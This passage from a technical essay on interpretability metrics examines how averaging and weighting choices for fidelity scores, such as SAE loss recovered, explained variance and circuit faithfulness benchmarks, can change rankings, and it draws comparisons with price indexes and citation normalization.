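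They then created 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three tasks and three models and searched for a circuit in each one. The average Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. On average, the circuits gave a different output from the model on 44% of inputs, with a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points between resamples. A confidence interval for one fixed circuit leaves out this variation.

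Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report both kinds of variation from at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8. Their own bootstrap average is below that threshold.

Some of the instability comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits found with their new edge-scoring method were at least as similar across sets as those found with EAP-IG, and often more similar, with about the same unfaithfulness.

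*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses the bootstrap to choose edges, keeping those whose scores are consistently positive or negative across resamples. But its confidence interval divides the standard deviation across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. That standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error, so the division makes the interval too narrow. If an edge has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across 100 resamples, the published formula gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2, when it should run from about −1 to 3. More resamples would narrow the published interval without adding any information about the model.

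Circuits with different edges can share a mechanism and have similar scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency, but worked about equally well on all the words. In the four larger models, the edges common to most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

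Researchers therefore can't estimate the uncertainty of a fidelity score from the overlap between circuits. They would have to repeat the search on each resample and score every resulting circuit on prompts not used to find it.

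## Weighting and averaging across batches, datasets and models

Published scores usually go through several rounds of averaging. For an SAE, a program may average token losses over each batch and then average the results over the dataset's batches. The researcher may then average over datasets, layers and models. Each round needs a formula and a set of weights, but a paper may describe only the last round.

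### Consistency in aggregation

Statistical offices also calculate price indexes in stages, combining brands of bread and other items into a food index, then combining food with other categories into the whole index. They call a formula consistent in aggregation if applying it in stages gives the same number as applying it once to all the items.

Suppose group *k* contains $n_k$ of the *n* items and has a total full gap $G_k$ and a total recovered gap $H_k$. Its ratio of means is $R_k = H_k/G_k$, and the ratio of means over all the items is

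$$R=\frac{\sum_k H_k}{\sum_k G_k}=\sum_k\frac{G_k}{\sum_j G_j}\,R_k$$

The ratio of means is therefore consistent if each group's weight is its share of the total full gap. For the other two averages, the weight must be the group's share of the items.

| Formula | Weight of group *k* | Equal weights also work if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | $n_k/n$ | all groups have the same number of items |
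| Ratio of means | $G_k/\sum_j G_j$ | all groups have the same total full gap |
| Geometric mean | $n_k/n$, as an exponent | all groups have the same number of items |

No weighting of the batch medians makes the median consistent across batches. Two batches with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 have medians of 0.2 and 0.4, and the median of all six scores is 0.35. If all three scores were 0.2 in the first batch and 0.4 in the second, the batch medians would be the same but the overall median would be 0.30.

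Leaving out the weights can produce a number that matches none of the formulas. If prompts A and B from the earlier example are in one batch and prompt C is in another, the batches have ratios of means of 0.87 and 3.0, and their unweighted average is 1.93. That is further from 1 than the ratio of means (0.90) or the mean of ratios (1.57) over the three prompts.

The covariance relation also holds between groups. The overall ratio of means minus the plain average of the group scores equals the covariance of $G_k$ and $R_k$, divided by the mean of $G_k$. The error is small if the groups have similar total gaps, which is why batch averaging does little harm when batches are large and random. In an earlier example, half of all prompts had a full gap of 4 and a fidelity ratio of 0.9, and the rest had a full gap of 1 and a ratio of 0.5. If a program computes a ratio of means for each random batch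 and averages the results, the expected score depends on the batch size:

| Prompts per batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average of batch scores | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.820 |

With one prompt per batch, the result is the mean of ratios. As batches grow, it approaches the ratio of means, and doubling the batch size roughly halves the remaining difference. A researcher who changes the batch size to fit a smaller graphics card can therefore change the score slightly without changing the dictionary.

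Programs also often store a batch's average loss per token instead of its total loss. The weight is then the average gap times the number of tokens in the batch. This matters if some batches contain fewer tokens than others, for instance because the program skips the padding added to short texts.

### What the software computes

Rajamanoharan and colleagues define loss recovered using average losses over the whole evaluation dataset. Karvonen and colleagues' formula refers only to each run's cross-entropy loss, so the division could be done once per batch or once for the whole dataset.

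Documentation that specifies the averaging can still describe it incorrectly. AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, a page from the manual of an SAE library, gives a formula that averages the fidelity ratios of individual validation items. The code on the same page instead computes a ratio of means, by adding each batch's losses to three running totals and dividing once at the end. It also sums the totals from different processors before dividing, so the result doesn't depend on how the user splits the data.

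The manual's worked example can't reveal the mismatch because its three items have the same losses: 2 for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction and 5 with zeros. The printed formula and the code both give 0.667. For one such item and another with losses of 2, 2.9 and 3, the printed formula would give 0.38 and the code 0.53.

Explained variance is where common software has actually used a mean of ratios. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, reported that SAELens, a library for training and testing SAEs, and SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, divided separately for each token. He credits Josh Engels with pointing out the difference. If $x_i$ is the activation on token *i*, $\hat x_i$ its reconstruction and μ the average activation, the two versions of the unexplained fraction are

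$$\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2}{\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Statistics usually defines the fraction as in the pooled version on the left. The per-token version on the right gives more influence to tokens whose activations are close to the average, and it becomes unstable if one of them is very close. Heimersheim considers the per-token version less principled, and he offered to help change the benchmark's code or add the other version as an option. He also mentions a third variant, which calculates the fraction for each dimension of the activation and averages over dimensions.

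The discrepancy had caused an error in one of his own results. He wanted to know whether simple clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres, explains as much variance as an SAE. He first concluded that clustering explains up to 90%, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active features match it. But he had calculated the clustering figures with the pooled formula and taken the SAE figures from the benchmark, which used the per-token formula. He had also forgotten to subtract the average activation, which he considers the smaller mistake. After he fixed both, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones.

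Heimersheim found that the two versions were roughly proportional across SAEs within a layer, so either can be used to rank SAEs on the same layer. But the proportionality factor differed between the two layers he plotted, so the choice of version can change an average over layers or a comparison between them.

The pooled formula also has a weakness, which is that one token can dominate the score. Language models often produce a far larger activation on the first token of a text than on the others. Suppose that in a text of 128 tokens the first token's squared distance from the average is 1,000 times that of each other token, which gives it 89% of the weight. An SAE that reconstructs this token perfectly and explains half the variance on every other token scores 0.94 by the pooled formula and 0.50 by the per-token formula. The per-token score is more useful here, but excluding the first token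 would be a cleaner solution than changing the formula.

### When weights decide which dictionary is better

The weights matter more when averaging across datasets, because the datasets are few and can differ greatly. Suppose two datasets have full gaps of 10 and 1. Dictionary X has fidelity ratios of 0.95 and 0.60 on them, and dictionary Y has 0.90 on both.

| | Dataset 1 (*g* = 10) | Dataset 2 (*g* = 1) | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
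|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.918** | 0.775 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | **0.900** |

X is ahead by 0.05 on the first dataset and behind by 0.30 on the second. A weighted mean ranks X higher if the first dataset has more than six times the weight of the second. Weighting by full gaps gives the first dataset ten times the weight, so X ranks higher.

Something similar happens with real data. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary dense SAEs with a design that stores far fewer numbers in its decoder. It reports the losses of the intact and zero-ablated models at five places in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, so a reader can calculate the full gaps. The Expander column below shows the version with about a tenth of the dense SAE's decoder values. The last two rows are averages calculated here from the published figures.

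| Model and layer | Full gap | Dense SAE | Expander SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 5.49 | 0.938 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 9.29 | 0.947 | 0.859 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 5 | 5.31 | −0.550 | 0.036 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 8.00 | 0.949 | 0.836 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 9.00 | 0.946 | 0.836 |
| Mean of ratios | | 0.646 | **0.677** |
| Ratio of means | | **0.732** | 0.725 |

The dense SAE is better in four of the five places and much worse in layer 5 of the smaller model, where replacing the activations with its reconstruction does more damage than replacing them with zeros. That layer has the smallest full gap, so the ratio of means gives the failure less weight, which keeps the dense SAE narrowly ahead. The paper leaves the layer out of its main comparison because even the dense SAE fails there. Without that layer, the dense SAE is better under any average, so excluding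 it matters more than the choice of formula.

Full gaps are also doubtful weights for layers. The same paper gives full gaps of 13.69 and 21.01 for layers 12 and 24 of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B. With layer 24 set to zero, the loss is 23.3, about twice what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 150,000 tokens. Weighting by the gap would give layer 24 the most influence largely because zeros are an unnatural input there. Adding losses from separate experiments on different layers also doesn't produce a meaningful total.

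Equal weights also hide differences in how much loss the reconstructions add. The dense SAE scores 0.936 on Qwen's layer 24 and 0.938 on Pythia-70M's layer 1, but its reconstruction adds 1.34 to the loss on Qwen and only 0.34 on Pythia-70M.

### Circuit sizes, tasks and models in one benchmark

Mueller and colleagues average over circuit size, so that the comparison of methods doesn't depend on how many edges a researcher decides to keep. In their benchmark, they use each method to build ten circuits, which keep 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges, and calculate the faithfulness *f* of each.

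It combines the ten values into two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line *f* = 1, and 0 is best. CMD uses the absolute value of 1 − *f* at each size, so a small circuit's shortfall can't cancel a large circuit's overshoot. But it can't undo any cancelling between prompts that happened when *f* was calculated.

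The benchmark calculates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The result is a weighted sum of the ten values, and each circuit's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours on the size axis. These are the weights that follow:

| Share of edges kept | 0.1–2% (five circuits) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
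| Weight | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.250 |

The circuit with half of all edges has twelve times the weight of the five smallest circuits combined. Yet researchers usually want small circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at up to 10% of the edges and 1 from 20% would have a CMD of 0.15. A method with a faithfulness of 1 at up to 10% and 0.7 at 20% and 50% would do worse, at 0.18. If the benchmark plotted size on a logarithmic scale, the five smallest circuits would have half of the total weight.

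The circuit with 100% of the edges is the model itself, so its faithfulness is always 1. This adds 0.25 to every method's CPR and nothing to its CMD. A method that recovers nothing at any smaller size therefore scores 0.75 on CMD, which makes 0.75 a better baseline for judging a CMD than 1. The random circuits in the benchmark score between 0.68 and 0.75.

The benchmark mostly avoids averaging across tasks and models. Its table has a separate column for each combination of task and model it tested, except that it averages addition and subtraction into one arithmetic score. It separates the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions, because the models' accuracy on them differs so much. Still, Mueller and colleagues conclude that one method performs best "on average", and readers of any leaderboard will want a single ranking.

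That ranking depends on the stages. The following averages use the published CMD scores of three gradient-based methods that estimate each edge's effect. EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates it in one step, and the two versions of EAP-IG average over several steps. All three use resample ablation. The scores fill eleven columns, which cover four models and five tasks, counting the two halves of ARC as separate tasks.

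| How the average is formed (lower is better) | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven columns equally | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Within each model, then over models | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| Within each task, then over tasks | 0.083 | 0.129 | 0.082 |

EAP-IG-inputs leads clearly in the first two rows but is level with EAP in the third. EAP-IG-activations is well behind EAP in the first and third rows and about level with it in the second. The weak results for EAP-IG-activations are on the ARC questions with Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 accounts for five of the eleven columns but only a quarter of the weight when each model counts equally. The published scores have two decimals, so differences of a few thousandths are not meaningful.

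The choice of formula also matters here. Over the ten columns where neither score rounds to zero, the arithmetic mean of EAP-IG-activations is 39% higher than that of EAP-IG-inputs, but their geometric means differ by less than 2%. In the geometric mean, several smaller proportional decreases offset an increase from 0.11 to 0.30 on one task. One of those decreases, from 0.02 to 0.01, could be mostly rounding.

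Gaps in a table can also make averages misleading. UGS, a method that learns which edges to keep, needs too much memory for the larger models and has scores in only three of the eleven columns. It averages 0.087 in those columns, while EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.043. Comparing UGS with the overall EAP-IG-inputs average of 0.068 would make the two methods seem closer than they are on the columns they share. Statistical offices avoid this mistake by comparing only products whose prices they have for both periods.

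### An early case in module networks

Researchers have known for some time that such choices can alter a ranking. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks built from modules that each have an intended job. To check the statement that all the dogs in a picture are black, for instance, one module should find the dogs, another should pick out the black ones, and a third should count. The network can give the right answer even if its modules don't do these jobs. The paper calls a module faithful if its output matches what people marked in the picture. Averaging this measure raises the same problem, even though it isn't a share of recovered behaviour.

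For each module, precision is the share of the selected image regions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct regions that the module selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and averaged over examples. In an appendix, they also pooled the counts over the whole dataset before dividing, and averaged over individual uses of a module. The networks below differ mainly in how they count.

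| Network | Average over examples | Pooled counts | Average over module uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Sum-count | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Graph-count | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Graph-count, pretrained | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, isolated words and pretrained | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The best and worst networks stay the same, and the difference between them is statistically significant with all three methods. Sum-count moves from a tie for fourth place to second. Results for single modules change more. For the module that locates one object in relation to another, Layer-count has the highest score of all the networks when scores are averaged over examples, 0.27 against 0.21 for the last network in the table. With pooled counts, Layer-count scores 0.05 and that network scores 0.11.

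The covariance relation helps explain Layer-count's results. Its overall precision is 0.39 when averaged over examples but 0.069 when pooled. Pooling weights each example by the number of regions the modules selected, so the modules must have been wrong most often where they selected the most regions, a failure that averaging over examples largely conceals.

### What should play the role of spending shares?

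A consumer price index ultimately weights products by how much people spend on them. Early index makers, including Jevons, treated each price relative as one observation of a general trend and weighted them all equally. Correa Moylan Walsh objected that a single price quotation can represent many articles or few. If rent doubles and the price of pepper halves, households' total costs rise because they spend far more on rent. Keynes extended the criticism in *A Treatise on Money* (1930), arguing that changes in relative prices aren't random errors around a common trend and that an index without explicit weights really has haphazard ones.

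The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people with no grounds for favouring one item over another should treat them alike. This is sensible for three brands of bread when nobody knows how many loaves of each the shop sold. But the resulting weights depend on how the items are divided. Suppose a benchmark splits the first dataset in the example with dictionaries X and Y into ten topics, and each dictionary scores the same on every topic as it did on the whole dataset. The mean of ratios for X rises from 0.775 to 0.918, and X overtakes Y, although neither dictionary has changed. Counting ARC as two tasks instead of one changes the weights in the same way.

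Researchers also have more information than the principle assumes. They know how many tokens each dataset contains and how many prompts came from each template, and they can often estimate how common each kind of text is in use. Lack of information is a better reason to weight prompts within a template equally than to weight datasets equally.

Spending is price times quantity. The quantity's closest counterpart is how often an item occurs in the use that the researcher cares about. If $q_i$ is that frequency, a fixed-basket index becomes

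$$\frac{\sum_i q_i h_i}{\sum_i q_i g_i}$$

and the "spending share" of item *i* is $q_i g_i/\sum_j q_j g_j$. The ordinary ratio of means sets all the frequencies equal. It uses the gaps as weights but takes the frequencies from whatever the test set happens to contain.

Suppose the full gaps for X and Y are average losses per token. X adds 0.5 per token on the first dataset and 0.4 on the second, while Y adds 1.0 and 0.1. X does less total damage if more than 37.5% of the tokens in actual use resemble the first dataset. This threshold is more useful than either average in the earlier table, because it shows that the choice between X and Y depends on the mix of tokens in actual use.

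Weighting by frequency suits questions about a model's overall behaviour. It suits claims about mechanisms less well, since a safety researcher may be looking for a mechanism that the model rarely uses. In that case the weights have to reflect importance, and the data don't supply them. In 1967 the economist Henri Theil explained index weights by imagining price relatives drawn at random so that every dollar of spending, rather than every product, has the same chance of selection. A researcher can likewise ask whether every token, prompt, template, task or model should have the same chance.

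### Why the cost-of-living argument does not carry over

Economists have another argument for the geometric mean, which starts from how consumers behave. A cost-of-living index compares the minimum spending a household needs to stay equally well off at old and new prices. Households can respond to a price rise by buying less of that product and more of another. If they always spend a fixed share $s_i$ of their budget on product *i*, the index is

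$$\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i^{\,\text{new}}}{p_i^{\,\text{old}}}\right)^{s_i}$$

With equal shares, this is the Jevons formula. If a household spends half its money on each of two products and the price of one doubles, the fixed basket costs 50% more. The household needs only 41% more money to stay as well off, because it can buy more of the other product instead.

The substitution argument for the geometric mean applies only when a buyer chooses quantities in response to prices, and fidelity scores have no such buyer. The recovered gap takes the place of the new price, so someone would have to use a prompt less often whenever a circuit recovered more of the model's behaviour on it. Nobody does that, and there is no level of satisfaction to hold fixed. The geometric mean may still suit some scores for other reasons, which Nematallah gives for processor benchmarks. The case of a household that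 never substitutes is easier to apply to fidelity scores. Such a household's price index uses a fixed basket and corresponds to the frequency-weighted ratio of means.

### The same dispute over citation counts

Bibliometricians, who measure research through publications and citations, had a similar argument around 2010 and settled on the mean of ratios. Biologists cite far more than mathematicians, so a paper's citation count means little until one divides it by the average for papers of the same field and year. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University evaluated research groups with its "crown indicator", a ratio of means that divided a group's average number of citations by the average number expected for its papers.

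In *Caveats for the Journal and Field Normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") Evaluations of Research Performance*, Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010) objected to dividing one average by another. They argued that one should divide separately for each paper and then average the ratios, because a quotient of averages is legitimate only for normally distributed data and citations are highly skewed. To show the effect, they recalculated a then-recent evaluation for which they had the underlying data.

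In an invented example, two groups each have a biology paper with 20 expected citations and a mathematics paper with 2.

| | Biology paper (20 expected) | Mathematics paper (2 expected) | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20 citations | 6 citations | 1.18 | **2.00** |
| Group 2 | 30 citations | 2 citations | **1.45** | 1.25 |

A ratio of means gives the biology paper ten times the weight of the mathematics paper, which is hard to justify in an indicator meant to remove differences between fields. This seems a better objection than skewness, because a ratio of means estimates the ratio of two population averages whatever the shape of the distributions.

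The bibliometrician Henk Moed defended the old indicator as a measure of the impact of a group's whole body of work. On that view, a group's output has one total, much as a text has one total loss. Weighting by expected citations also limits the influence of very recent papers. A paper published last month may have an expected count close to zero, so one early citation gives it an enormous ratio. Prompts with small full gaps cause the same problem.

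The centre nevertheless changed its method. In *Towards a New Crown Indicator* (2011), Waltman, van Eck and colleagues at the centre compared the two formulas and concluded that the mean of ratios has better properties. In a companion study, they found very small differences between the formulas for countries and large institutions, and somewhat larger ones for research groups and journals. They also suggested leaving out the most recent publications, which in effect filters out small denominators.

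Their main theoretical argument concerns a property they call consistency, which is different from consistency in aggregation. If two groups have the same number of papers and each adds a paper with the same field, year and citations, their order shouldn't change. Suppose one group has a paper with 2 citations where 1 was expected, and another has a paper with 15 where 10 were expected. The first group leads by 2.0 to 1.5. Now each adds an uncited paper with 10 expected citations. The order reverses under the ratio of means, because the first group falls to 0.18 and the second to 0.75. The first group still leads under the mean of ratios, by 1.0 to 0.75.

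This argument doesn't apply when researchers test two dictionaries on the same items with the same baseline. Both dictionaries then have the same total full gap, so adding an item on which they recover equal amounts can't reverse their ranking by the ratio of means. The argument does apply to comparisons of circuits from papers that used different prompts or models, because the total full gaps then differ, as they do between research groups.
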